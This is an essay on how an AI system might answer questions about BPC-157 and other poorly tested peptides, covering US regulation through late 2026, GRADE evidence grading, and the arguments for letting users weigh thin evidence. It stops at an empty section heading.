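# How an AI should answer about substances backed mostly by animal studies and sellers

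## What these substances are, who sells them and what the law allows

BPC-157 is a synthetic chain of 15 amino acids that people inject, swallow or spray into the nose, mostly hoping to heal an injury. No country has approved it as a medicine. It is one of the best known of a loose group of injectable peptides and supplements whose support comes largely from experiments on rodents, plausible accounts of how they might work, and sellers' web pages. Many people now ask AI systems about these substances, and a typical question is whether BPC-157 heals a torn tendon.

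The answer is hard to write well because there are many studies of BPC-157 but very little evidence from people. PubMed, a major database of medical research, lists roughly 200 studies of it with consistently positive results, according to the magazine Undark's investigation *How a Croatian Lab Spawned a Buzzy Peptide Now Popular With MAHA*. In rodents, the substance appears to speed the healing of tendons, ligaments and muscle. In 2026, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, searched for human studies and found about 80 people who had received it. Their findings are in the slide deck that opens with Lash (2026), *FDA Introductory Remarks*. The study that came closest to examining tendons involved 17 patients with knee pain, and nobody has shown that BPC-157 heals tendons in people.

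The reviewers searched the internet and found BPC-157 sold as capsules, oral sprays, nasal sprays and injections, for stomach complaints and for healing wounds and injuries. An AI system that searches for BPC-157 is likely to find sellers' pages alongside journal articles.

### Peptides and supplements

A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, the units from which the body builds proteins. Insulin and semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, are both peptides approved by the FDA. Their approvals rest on trials of those two drugs, which are not evidence about other peptides such as BPC-157. A peptide's effects depend on which amino acids it contains, their order, and what it binds to in the body. Semaglutide imitates a known gut hormone at a known receptor, but the FDA reviewers wrote in the Lash slides that nobody has identified BPC-157's molecular target. TB-500, the other peptide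 that people ask about most, is a fragment of seven amino acids copied from a longer natural peptide called thymosin β4. The fragment may not have the same properties as thymosin β4, and the reviewers found no record of anyone giving TB-500 to a patient in a study.

"BPC-157" is a common name with no official standing, and the FDA has encountered several salts and derivatives sold under it. When two organizations asked the agency to let pharmacies use BPC-157, each named the plain peptide but enclosed a certificate of analysis (a laboratory document stating the identity and purity of a sample) for a different form, the acetate salt.

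In the United States, a dietary supplement is a product meant to be swallowed that contains a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar ingredient. Since the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, the law has treated supplements more like food than drugs. Manufacturers don't need FDA approval before selling a supplement, but if it contains an ingredient new to the market since 1994, they generally have to notify the agency 75 days before sale and explain why they expect the product to be safe.

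The same law lets the maker print claims about the "structure or function" of the body, for instance that a product supports joint health. The maker may not claim that the product treats, cures or prevents a disease, so "relieves arthritis" would make it an unapproved drug. For a structure or function claim, the company must have evidence that the wording is truthful, tell the FDA about the claim within 30 days after sales begin, and add a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated the statement. It does not have to show the FDA the evidence first. A reader who sees "supports tendon health" on a bottle can therefore infer that the company chose wording the law permits, but very little about the product's effect on tendons.

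An injection cannot be a supplement, since the definition covers only what people swallow. The FDA treats BPC-157 as an unapproved drug.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers usually start by testing a substance on cells in a dish. Such a test can show that the substance affects living cells at a given concentration, but not that it would reach those cells in a body or last long enough to act. TB-500 has been sold for wound healing partly on the basis of its parent molecule, but it did not help close a gap that researchers had scratched into a layer of cultured cells.

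Animal experiments test a substance in a whole body, where organs absorb it, break it down and may be harmed by it. They can show an effect on a real injury and give a first idea of dose and toxicity. Results can also differ between species. In a 28-day safety study of BPC-157, a standard measure of clotting time went down in rats and up in dogs. Preclinical evidence is everything learned from cells and animals before any test in people. Most mechanistic claims also come from this stage. These are claims that a substance works by acting on a named biological pathway, such as the growth of new blood vessels. Researchers have proposed that pathway for BPC-157, but the FDA reviewers regard its mechanism as unknown.

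In a case series, a doctor treats a number of patients and writes down what happened. It can reveal an unexpected harm or give a reason to run a proper trial, but it can't show whether the drug or something else made patients feel better. Injured tendons, for example, often improve with time and rest. Edwin Lee, a Florida endocrinologist who campaigns for access to peptides, has published three studies of BPC-157 in clinic patients. Undark reported that each had between two and 16 participants and no comparison group. The number of people using a drug is even weaker evidence. Matthew Lash, who oversees compounding compliance at the FDA, reminded the agency's advisers in July 2026 that data on how much of a drug pharmacies dispense is not clinical evidence about its benefits or risks.

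A randomized controlled trial deals with this problem by assigning people to the drug or a placebo by chance, so that the two groups differ in little else. The FDA approved bremelanotide, itself a peptide, in 2019 for low sexual desire in premenopausal women, after two trials with 1,247 participants. The family physician Rennie (2026) reports in *Is BPC-157 Legal Now?* that about 25 percent of treated women had a meaningful increase in desire, against about 17 percent on placebo. A clinic without a placebo group would have credited the drug with all of the improvement, although the difference between the groups was about eight women in a hundred. The FDA reviewers discussed one randomized trial of BPC-157, which tested an enema for a bowel disease in 53 people.

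A systematic review collects every study that meets rules set in advance and judges them together. This guards against selecting only favorable studies, but the review can be no more reliable than the studies it includes. In *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*, the physician Gounder (2026) cites a 2026 systematic review of BPC-157 for injuries and tissue repair. The reviewers found three human studies with 30 people in all and rated the evidence very low. The existence of a systematic review is therefore a much weaker recommendation for BPC-157 than it sounds.

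### Research-use labels and compounding

Thousands of Americans take BPC-157, and by Gounder's account nearly every one of them orders it from websites that label it "for research use only". The label presents the product as laboratory material, but the buyers inject it into themselves. Undark traces the practice to around 2010, when bodybuilders took an interest in peptides that nobody could legally sell as medicines in the US or the UK. Sellers called them "research chemicals" and hoped that this amounted to a loophole. The label gives sellers little protection in the US, where whether a product is legally a drug depends on its intended use. Enforcement is difficult, however. Tenille Davis of the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, a trade group, described the FDA's warning letters to sellers of another unapproved peptide as a game of Whac-A-Mole, because new websites appear as fast as the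 agency can send letters.

This open sale of unapproved drugs outside the pharmacy system is called the gray market. It helps explain why the missing trials still haven't been run. A company that paid for a large trial of BPC-157 would then compete with vendors who had paid for none, and patients who can order a vial may not want to join a trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo.

The legal alternative under dispute is compounding, in which a pharmacy, or sometimes a doctor, prepares a drug for an individual patient without the approval that a manufactured drug needs. For example, a patient who cannot swallow tablets may need a liquid that no company makes. Section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act limits the ingredients. According to the FDA's briefing document for the July meeting (2026), a pharmacy may use a substance only if it meets an official published quality standard,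 is a component of an approved drug, or is on the 503A Bulks List. BPC-157 has no official standard and is in no approved drug, so a pharmacy may use it only if it is on the list.

The FDA decides whether to list a substance by weighing how well chemists have characterized it, how safe it is, the evidence that it works, and how pharmacies have used it in the past. It does not strictly require a trial. Lash also told the advisers that a pharmacy under section 503A does not have to enclose instructions for use, follow the manufacturing rules that bind drug companies, or report side effects to the FDA. Unless the entry sets limits, the pharmacy may prepare the substance for any use and to be given by any route. The FDA's reviewers assessed BPC-157 only for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. Listing it without limits would have let pharmacies supply it for tendons, which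 the review had not considered.

### From the 2023 restriction to December 2026

The legal status of BPC-157 changed several times in three years, but none of those changes added any trial evidence, so its legal status is a poor stand-in for evidence.

In September 2023 the FDA placed more than a dozen peptides, including BPC-157, in Category 2, its category for substances proposed for compounding that raised significant safety concerns. The agency cited possible immune reactions, impurities and limited human data. The law firm McDermott, in *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* (2026), says this effectively banned compounding them.

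On April 15, 2026, the FDA announced that it would remove 12 peptides, including BPC-157, from Category 2. It acted on procedural grounds, because the organizations that had nominated the peptides had withdrawn their nominations, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026). The removal did not allow pharmacies to compound them. The FDA tolerated compounding with Category 1 substances while it considered them, but only one of the 12, GHK-Cu, had reached that category, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *50 Shades of Legally Gray*.

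The FDA then put seven peptides before its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee on July 23 and 24. The agency's scientists advised against listing any of them, but the committee backed six, which *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called a highly unusual move. The vote for BPC-157 was eight to six, with one abstention. Supporters argued that doctors had long used these substances, that weak patent protection left companies no incentive to seek approval, and that listing would bring more scrutiny than the gray market gets. Opponents answered that the data on safety and benefit were too thin and that the public would see a listing as an endorsement. The committee's makeup also became an issue. The agency had named eight new members some weeks earlier, and by Gounder's account six of them had ties to the wellness industry. The vote was advisory, and a listing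 needs a formal FDA rule, which McDermott's lawyers thought might come in 2027 or take several years.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, did not wait for one before publishing its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) on October 30. This is a notice that HHS does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies and doctors who compound the six peptides. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) points out that the notice came from the office of Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., not from the FDA. HHS called the policy a draft that binds neither the department nor the public. It gave public interest in the peptides and the lack of approved products as its reasons, and repeated that the FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness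 or quality before sale. The department told Gounder that the policy "does not grant FDA approval or establish clinical safety and effectiveness."

Some of the policy's conditions are stricter than a plain listing would have been. Each patient needs a prescription. A product may contain only one of the six peptides, so that doctors can trace a side effect to it. The raw ingredient must come with a certificate of analysis naming the original manufacturer, and pharmacies must report serious side effects. HHS also limited each peptide to certain forms. The table lists these forms, which Rennie took from the policy's appendix, along with the uses that the FDA's reviewers examined and the votes as McDermott recorded them.

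| Peptide | Use the FDA reviewed | July vote (yes–no–abstain) | Forms under the October policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8–6–1 | Injection, oral, on the skin |
| KPV | Wounds, inflammatory conditions | 8–6–1 | Oral, on the skin |
| TB-500 | Wounds | 8–6–1 | Injection |
| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis | 7–5–2 | Injection |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7–4–1 | Injection |
| Semax | Cerebral ischemia, migraine, trigeminal neuralgia | 8–5–1 | Nasal |
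| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, insomnia, narcolepsy | 6–7–1 | Not covered |

For BPC-157, the policy covers injection under the skin or into muscle, products taken by mouth and products applied to the skin. None of the human studies that the FDA reviewers listed used these permitted routes. In those studies, doctors gave the peptide as an enema, into the knee joint, into the bladder or into a vein.

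The question "Is it legal now?" therefore needs more than a yes or no. BPC-157 remains an unapproved drug and is still not on the list, but HHS has said it will not take action against pharmacies that prepare it on prescription under these conditions. That promise does not cover online vendors of research-use vials or bind the states. Ohio's pharmacy board has suspended pharmacies for compounding peptides without clear federal authorization, and Jeff Cohen of the American Peptide Association expects that some states may not follow the federal government's lead.

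Two large telehealth companies began selling peptides within three weeks of the notice, but neither started with any of the six peptides covered by the October policy. Noom launched its OpenRx brand on November 17 with injections of sermorelin and NAD+, an oxytocin tablet, and a tablet combining oxytocin, bremelanotide and tadalafil (the drug in Cialis). Hims & Hers launched Peptides+ the next day with sermorelin, NAD+, glutathione, vitamin B12 and L-carnitine. StockAnalysis' *Hims & Hers pushes beyond weight loss with Peptides+* (2026) wrongly describes the Hims & Hers treatments as offered under the October policy. Rennie compared both launches with the policy line by line and found none of the six on sale at either company as of November 24. Hims & Hers may yet add one, since Gounder reported in October that it planned to sell BPC-157. Noom offers its injectable sermorelin for "muscle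 support" and its injectable NAD+ for "energy", the sort of phrases supplement makers use.

On December 2, Targeted News Service carried a comment letter from the Collaborative for Evidence-Based Medicines objecting that the HHS policy would allow the compounding of unproven peptides despite the FDA's safety concerns. The service also carried a letter supporting the policy from the American Academy of Peptide Medicine, which had met with White House reviewers about the draft in October. The advisory committee is due to consider five more peptides by the end of February 2027.

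## The view that an answer should report the graded evidence and go no further

An AI system could answer the tendon question by reporting how good the evidence in humans is, in words no stronger than that evidence supports, and then stopping. It would not guess whether BPC-157 will turn out to work or tell the user whether to take it. The most developed tool for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which systematic reviewers and guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how sure one can be that an estimated effect is near the true one. GRADE's developers wrote for those reviewers and panels, so applying it to an AI's answers extends their argument.

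The best reason for extending the grading rule to an AI is the material the AI has to work from. BPC-157 has some 200 favorable papers, many of them confidently written. *Multifunctionality and Possible Medical Application of the BPC 157 Peptide* (Józwiak, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) refers to "therapeutic effects, which have been confirmed in several reports", though the experiments it describes are overwhelmingly on animals. An AI that takes its tone from its sources will sound just as sure. Under a grading rule, the tone depends on what kind of study researchers ran and on whom, so another hundred rat experiments would not make the answer about people any more confident. The rule also lets others check the answer. A doctor who disagrees with a rating can point to the step that went wrong, which is hardly possible with an AI's overall impression of a literature.

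Another reason to stop at the evidence is that an AI often doesn't know how bad the person's injury is or how much risk they will accept, and whether to take a poorly tested drug depends on both.

### How GRADE arrives at a rating

A rating always applies to a specific question, which states the population, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. For example, reviewers might ask whether adults with a torn tendon who get BPC-157 injected under the skin are more likely than those given a placebo to have normal use of the limb after three months. Reviewers also choose what they want to be certain about, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the target of the rating. They might rate their certainty that a drug speeds healing at all, or that it speeds healing enough for a patient to notice. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and many co-authors set out Core GRADE,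 a simplified version of the GRADE method, in seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ*.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence at four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomized trials start at high. Observational studies, in which patients or their doctors chose the treatment, start at low because people who get a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove all of the difference. Case series also start at low, but reviewers almost always move them down to very low because they have no untreated group (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*).

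Reviewers can lower a rating for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** researchers ran the studies in ways that could distort the result, for instance by letting patients know whether they were getting the drug.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Imprecision:** too few people took part to pin down the size of the effect.
- **Indirectness:** the studies tested different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
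- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results probably never appeared.

Bias can greatly change an estimate. Guyatt's team cite a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which the drugs appeared to shorten hospital stays by 4.4 days in six weaker trials, but by only one day in three sounder trials with more than three times as many patients.

Publication bias is harder to deal with because reviewers have to guess what went unpublished. They could check for antidepressants because the FDA had records of 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. Someone reading only the journals would have found that 48 of 51 trials looked positive, when the real share was about half. Consistently favorable results, such as those for BPC-157, are therefore weaker evidence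 than they seem.

Reviewers can also raise a rating. If a sound observational study finds that a treatment more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, they consider raising the certainty by one level, or by two levels if the risk changes more than fivefold. They may also raise it when larger doses have larger effects, although this pattern can mislead. Coffee once appeared to raise the risk of pancreatic cancer more at higher doses, because people who drank more coffee also smoked more.

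A few treatments, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, never needed a formal study. Patients almost always did badly before doctors had adrenaline, and did so much better with it that nobody saw a reason to run one. Testimonials for BPC-157 can sound similar, but injured tendons often recover without a drug. The kinesiologist Phillips (2026) also notes in *The peptide problem* that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Symptoms at that point are likely to ease anyway.

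Under GRADE, a study without a comparison group can provide good evidence about some harms. For example, a study of more than 97,000 colonoscopy patients gave reliable rates of bleeding and bowel perforation because both are so rare in people who have not just had the procedure. By the same reasoning, careful follow-up of people who inject peptides could produce good evidence about abscesses at the injection site without a randomized trial.

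*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) treats the move from graded evidence to a recommendation as a further step, in which a panel weighs benefits against harms and considers what patients value. A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody treatments for covid-19, which had reduced deaths in trials in 2020 and 2021. When the omicron variants took over, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized them much less well. The World Health Organization's panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence, and it still recommended strongly against the drugs. So an AI that goes straight from "very low certainty" to "don't take it" has skipped the step of weighing benefits, harms and what patients value.

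### Animal studies

Under GRADE, a rat experiment is indirect evidence about people because it studies a different population. How much to discount it depends on reasoning about biology, which Guyatt's team call less secure than direct evidence from the patients in question.

Reviewers can still assess whether the animal experiments were done well. They usually use a checklist from SYRCLE, a Dutch center for systematic reviews of animal studies. SYRCLE adapted it from the checklist for human trials used by Cochrane, an international network of systematic reviewers. It covers whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random and whether the person measuring the result knew which animals had received the drug. Some items are specific to laboratories, such as whether staff placed the cages at random, since light and temperature can vary across a room.

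*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* (2018) proposed applying all of GRADE to animal evidence. Its worked example concerned probiotics for pancreatitis, with death as the outcome. The rating fell from high to very low, losing two levels for risk of bias and imprecision and a third for indirectness.

Reviewers have not agreed on how much to lower a certainty rating when the evidence comes from animals rather than people. *Effect of Ghrelin on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of experiments on rats and mice, lowered it one level by default. *Effect of Carnosine or β-Alanine Supplementation on Markers of Glycemic Control* did the same but exempted nonhuman primates. *Electroacupuncture preconditioning and mitochondria-associated outcomes in animal models of myocardial ischemia-reperfusion injury* did not lower the rating, because its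 question was about animals, and warned readers not to extrapolate to patients. If an AI system that searches for pages and summarizes them copies the words "moderate certainty" from a review of the last kind, it may be reporting certainty about effects in rats, not in people.

The one-level discount also seems far too generous. Flawless rodent experiments would start at high certainty and end at moderate, which in GRADE's usual wording allows the claim that a drug "probably" works in people, even though many treatments succeed in animals and then fail in patients. Core GRADE does permit a two-level reduction, mostly for studies that measured a stand-in for the outcome patients care about. *A CE/TA-stratified systematic review and evidence map of matcha and green tea* offers a cleaner solution, using animal and cell results to assess plausibility but not to raise the certainty of conclusions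 about people. Anyone who wants human evidence to set the strength of an AI's claims should probably adopt that rule.

### The rating for BPC-157

The 2026 systematic review that Gounder cites gives the evidence for BPC-157 in injuries a rating of very low, the lowest on the scale. The review's total of 30 people matches the three human studies that Phillips lists, which had 16, 12 and two participants. Pharmacy Times' *Heal or Harm* (2026) describes the pilot studies behind that total as uncontrolled.

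Anyone who follows the GRADE steps will get the same result. The studies start at low, and the missing comparison groups take them to very low, which is the bottom of the scale. Imprecision and indirectness would otherwise lower the rating further. Even the human evidence is indirect for the question about a torn tendon, because the 16 patients had knee pain, the 12 were women with a bladder condition, and the two were healthy adults in a safety test.

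The animal evidence is much larger, but under the matcha reviewers' rule it does not change the rating. *Emerging Use of BPC-157 in Orthopaedic Sports Medicine*, a 2025 systematic review, included 36 studies, 35 of them preclinical.

### Three statements about missing evidence

People who write about BPC-157 tend to describe this situation with phrases that sound alike and mean different things.

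*The FDA and the Unproven Peptide BPC-157*, published by Worst Pills, Best Pills in November 2026, says "There is no evidence that BPC-157 is safe or effective." This is fair as shorthand for "no good evidence from people" but literally wrong, because rodent experiments and case series are evidence, however weak. It is also risky for an AI to say, because a user who has read about the rat studies may conclude that the system did not look, and then discount the rest of the answer. Guyatt's team criticize guideline panels for a similar habit of saying that no evidence exists when they mean no direct evidence.

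"There is evidence that it does not work" is a much stronger claim, and people often make it too early even about drugs tested in trials. Guyatt's team discuss a trial that gave 901 smokers nicotine replacement with either the antidepressant nortriptyline or a placebo. After a year, 11 percent of the nortriptyline group had quit, against 9 percent of the placebo group. The confidence interval ran from a quit rate 16 percent lower with the drug to one 87 percent higher. The trial showed neither that nortriptyline helps nor that it fails, since a large benefit was still possible. To show that BPC-157 does nothing for tendons, researchers would need trials big enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit, and they have not run one.

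The accurate description of BPC-157 is "not adequately tested". Cleveland Clinic's *What You Need To Know About BPC-157* (2026) says, "We don't know yet." An answer can also specify what evidence is missing. The Arthroscopy Association of North America's *Separating Promise From Proof* mentions a registered safety trial in healthy volunteers that ended early and never produced published results. Phillips mentions a newer randomized, placebo-controlled trial in people with hamstring strains. If researchers complete it and run it well, its results would be the first evidence on BPC-157 for a muscle injury to start with a high grade.

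The same confusion affects statements about harm, where it tends to favor the seller. Józwiak and her co-authors say BPC-157 has a "desirable safety profile" because researchers have reported few side effects. *Emerging Use*, a review from the same year, found no clinical safety data. Gounder quotes HHS dismissing the FDA reviewers' conclusion about KPV, another of the six peptides, because it "reflects an absence of information rather than an observed signal". But an absence of information is not evidence of safety. Gounder notes that a side effect affecting one user in 100 could go unseen among the roughly 80 people who have received BPC-157 in studies. Even if the researchers checked every participant for it, there is about a 45 percent chance that none of them would have had it (0.99 to the 80th power).

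### The wording that goes with each level

GRADE and Cochrane have a standard vocabulary for turning ratings into sentences. The table applies it to an imaginary drug for injured tendons. The last column matters because the same scale also covers claims that a drug does not work.

| Certainty | Meaning | If the studies suggest a benefit | If the studies suggest no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The drug speeds healing | The drug makes little or no difference to healing |
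| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The drug probably speeds healing | The drug probably makes little or no difference |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The drug may speed healing | The drug may make little or no difference |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | It is very uncertain whether the drug speeds healing | It is very uncertain whether the drug makes any difference |

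An AI is most likely to confuse low certainty with very low certainty. "BPC-157 may help tendons heal" is cautious in ordinary English, but in this vocabulary it claims low certainty, one level higher than the evidence supports. Guyatt and colleagues use "may" for nortriptyline on the basis of several randomized trials, including the one with 901 smokers. Using the same word for BPC-157 treats results from 30 people without a comparison group as equally strong evidence.

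Few users know the convention, and most will not notice a difference between "may help" and "it is very uncertain whether it helps". An answer therefore has to give the reason for the rating along with the phrase. Cochrane does this in its summary of platelet-rich injections for muscle, tendon and ligament injuries, where it rates the evidence very low "partly because most trials used flawed methods". For BPC-157, an answer can say in one sentence that the human studies covered about 30 people, had no comparison groups, and did not test torn tendons.

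An AI using this vocabulary can still describe the animal work. *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic* reports faster repair in rodents with severed Achilles tendons, and the AI can report this too, as long as the same sentence says that the repair was in rodents.

### Odds and mechanisms

Someone with a torn tendon wants to know the chance that the drug will help, and a rating of "very low certainty" does not give that chance. This is a fair objection to reporting only the graded evidence. A certainty rating describes how far an estimate may be from the truth, so a drug with a good chance of working and a drug with almost none can have the same rating. Very low is also the lowest level, so it covers very different amounts of evidence. Cochrane's reviewers gave that rating to platelet-rich injections after 19 trials, and BPC-157 has the same rating with no controlled trial for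 an injury.

A defender of strict reporting can reply that the studies contain no odds to report. *Emerging Use* reports that seven of 12 patients in the one knee study had relief for more than six months after BPC-157 injections. *From Regeneration to Analgesia*, a 2026 review, gives the figure as 11 of 12. Even if the two papers agreed, the study had no comparison group, so an AI that presented the figure as the drug's chance of success would be making up the odds.

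That reply is a good argument against inventing odds from these particular studies. It is less convincing against the broader complaint, because how earlier drugs fared after promising animal results is also evidence about the chances. A strict answer could include that record, labeled as a fact about drugs in general and not about BPC-157. This would go a little beyond the certainty rating and make the answer more useful.

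GRADE ranks trials at the top but still uses biology, despite the other common complaint that such a ranking throws it away. In the omicron case, laboratory results were enough to turn a panel against drugs that had saved lives in trials. Guyatt's team also hold that deciding on very low certainty evidence is better than deciding on none. But they also warn about hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, which doctors adopted early in the covid-19 pandemic on indirect evidence, with an enthusiasm the team call misguided.

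Mechanisms do seem to count for more against a treatment than for it, because a treatment works through a chain of steps that must all hold. If a laboratory shows that an antibody can no longer neutralize the virus, the chain is broken. If a peptide makes blood vessels grow, only one step is in place, and the tendon may still not heal any faster. Researchers have not even agreed on which step BPC-157 affects. Józwiak and her co-authors alone describe effects on nitric oxide, on antioxidant enzymes and on a receptor involved in blood vessel growth. A strict answer can mention these proposals as reasons to run a trial, but they leave the certainty rating at very low.

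## The view that users should weigh incomplete evidence for themselves

A rating of very low certainty doesn't settle whether anyone should take BPC-157. Some people who want access to it accept that the human evidence is thin, but think adults may act on thin evidence as long as they know what they are acting on. They were arguing about what the FDA, doctors and pharmacies should allow, but the argument extends fairly naturally to AI, since someone who has to decide alone will want more than a rating.

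Undark reports that in May 2025 Kennedy told Gary Brecka, a wellness entrepreneur, that the FDA should do the science on experimental treatments and tell the public what it learned, but should not dictate what doctors prescribe or patients take. Kennedy conceded that "you're going to get a lot of charlatans" and that some people will have bad results, but he thought that leaving everything to the drug industry was working no better.

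Edwin Lee makes the argument as a doctor. He heard about peptides at a conference in 2016, gave BPC-157 to patients at his Florida clinic, and tried other peptides when the patients seemed to respond well. He later founded Save Peptides, whose petition asking lawmakers to intervene had more than 9,000 signatures when Undark reported on it. Lee wants patients to have access to peptides while research continues. He ran his small studies partly to persuade the FDA to allow compounding, and he says a study with a comparison group is under way.

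The compounding pharmacists argue mainly about where people buy peptides. Scott Brunner, who heads the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, told ProPublica that the gray market will meet the demand if pharmacies can't, and that insisting on trials is right for most drugs "but not for this moment". Rosebush (2026), in *A chance for the FDA to right a wrong*, likewise wants patients to get peptides from licensed professionals rather than anonymous websites. They may well be right about supply, but purer BPC-157 is no more likely to heal a tendon if the peptide does nothing. Brunner's group acknowledges that it knows little about the safety of individual peptides.

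Long-term users argue from personal experience. One Reddit user, who spoke to Undark anonymously, had a joint condition so painful that at its worst he couldn't walk around the block, and doctors could do little for him. He read the literature, took BPC-157 and other peptides for more than a year, and wrote up his findings in a free 57-page guide. Exercise became easier and the pain went away. He never believed the drug had been proven safe, but he pointed out that approved drugs can have serious side effects too, and he thinks it reasonable to accept some unknowns for a medication that could change one's life.

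### Rat studies, mechanisms and testimonials

Supporters are right that rodent experiments, plausible mechanisms and users' reports are all evidence, and GRADE's developers would agree. The disagreement is over how much such evidence should persuade anyone.

Brunner says that where trials are missing, his side has "a ton" of testimonials. A testimonial is evidence that a drug works only if it is more likely when the drug works than when it doesn't. Suppose 60 percent of people with a sore tendon would feel better after two months anyway, and 75 percent would if BPC-157 worked. One favorable report then multiplies the odds that it works by only 1.25. Thousands of reports would add up if anyone knew how many of the people who write them would have improved anyway, and how many others tried the drug and wrote nothing. Nobody does, so collecting more testimonials does little to reduce the uncertainty.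 Ryan Beattie, a former rugby player who credits BPC-157 with helping him cut down on prescription painkillers, told Undark that he couldn't rule out a placebo effect.

Anyone who accepts users' reports of benefit should also accept their reports of harm. Reddit users have described itching all over the body, intense anxiety and an inability to feel pleasure after taking BPC-157. *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* (Maxmen, 2026) describes migraines, eye pain and fatigue among people who took experimental peptides. Like the favorable reports, these don't show that the peptides were the cause, since people also get migraines without taking peptides.

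Surveys by clinics are a little better, because they at least question a defined group. In late 2024 Terri DeNeui, founder of the peptide company Evexias Health Solutions, presented the FDA's advisers with a survey of 508 patients who had taken various peptides. According to ProPublica, 19 percent reported uncomfortable side effects and less than 1 percent an "adverse event". In a drug trial, researchers would count the uncomfortable side effects as adverse events too.

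### Who would pay for a trial

Supporters blame the missing trials on the gray market, which would deny a company the period of monopoly that normally repays the cost of testing a drug. Christopher Milne, formerly of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, told Undark that researchers would also struggle to tell whether participants in the placebo group were secretly buying BPC-157, because it leaves the body quickly.

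The broad form of this argument, that nobody will pay to test peptides, is false. Rosebush himself counts more than 100 approved peptide drugs. Companies usually get around the patent problem by altering a natural peptide. Eileen Kennedy of the American Peptide Society (no relation to the secretary) described this as making the peptide "more druglike" in Science News' *Peptides are unproven as health aids. FDA may unleash them anyway*. Semaglutide is the gut hormone GLP-1 with two amino acids changed and a fatty acid attached, so that one injection lasts a week. Tesamorelin is growth hormone-releasing hormone with a small chemical group added to slow its breakdown. Its maker tested it in about 800 people with HIV who had excess abdominal fat, and the FDA approved it in 2010. Each company had a new molecule it could patent.

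Gray-market sales don't always deter companies from running trials. Eli Lilly is still testing retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss peptide, even though gym-goers already inject it. But Lilly developed retatrutide itself and expects an enormous market for it.

A defender can reply that none of this helps plain BPC-157, the molecule in the vials. That is partly right, because Predrag Sikiric, the Zagreb pharmacologist behind most of the research, appears on patent applications going back to at least 1989, and patents generally last about 20 years. But even without a patent, a company that wins US approval for a new active ingredient generally gets five years before the FDA will accept an application for a generic copy. Sikiric's company Diagen has also advertised the sale of a patent on a "special stable version", though neither that patent nor the five-year period would stop the online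 vendors.

The funding argument fits BPC-157 less well, because people did find money to test it in humans and then did not publish the results in full. The Croatian drug company PLIVA tested it in two trials as an enema for ulcerative colitis in the 2000s, before bodybuilders had created much of a gray market. Undark could not establish that either trial ever appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A company that Sikiric part-owned, according to Croatian records, sponsored a 2015 trial of an oral version, and the team withdrew the data from the US trial registry before outside review. It is unknown why PLIVA stopped. It may have had commercial reasons, or the results may have been disappointing.

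A first useful trial would also cost far less than an approval program. If half of patients with a given tendon injury recover by three months without the drug, a trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent with it. The total, about 180 people, is 2 percent of the number who signed the Save Peptides petition. The trial would not be enough to satisfy the FDA, but users would learn far more from it than they know now.

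Even where the funding argument is right, it only explains why evidence is missing and gives no reason to think the drug works. Easier access could make the problem worse, because a company considering a trial would then have to compete with licensed pharmacies as well as websites.

### The cost of waiting

If BPC-157 works, everyone who goes without it while waiting for a trial is worse off for the delay. Supporters think regulators neglect this harm. There is reason to expect that, because officials who let a harmful drug through may face identifiable, angry victims, while the people who would have benefited from a good drug they held back never find out that it would have helped.

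The FDA's record on compounding partly supports the complaint. Congress created the rules for the bulks list in 1997, but ProPublica found that only six substances had completed the process, none of them a peptide or an injection. A former official told ProPublica that the agency "proceeded glacially". The industry added to the delay by nominating thousands of substances, including purified water and asparagus, often with no justification.

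The harm from delay depends on how many people are waiting, how much the drug would help them, and how likely it is to work. Nobody knows the last two for BPC-157. Someone who says that caution is keeping patients from recovering is therefore assuming that the drug works before trials have shown whether it does.

Harms from use can also stay hidden. In 2025, two women at an anti-aging festival in Las Vegas needed ventilators after injections that included peptides. Gounder writes that Nevada investigators could not get the product and never determined the cause. The doctor who ran the booth said he did not believe the peptides were responsible.

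The argument from delay is strongest for someone like the Reddit user, who has a disabling condition and no good treatment left to try. It is much weaker for a runner whose sore tendon will probably improve with rest and exercises, because the runner loses less by waiting and the unknown risks of the injection are the same.

### Harms that nobody has observed

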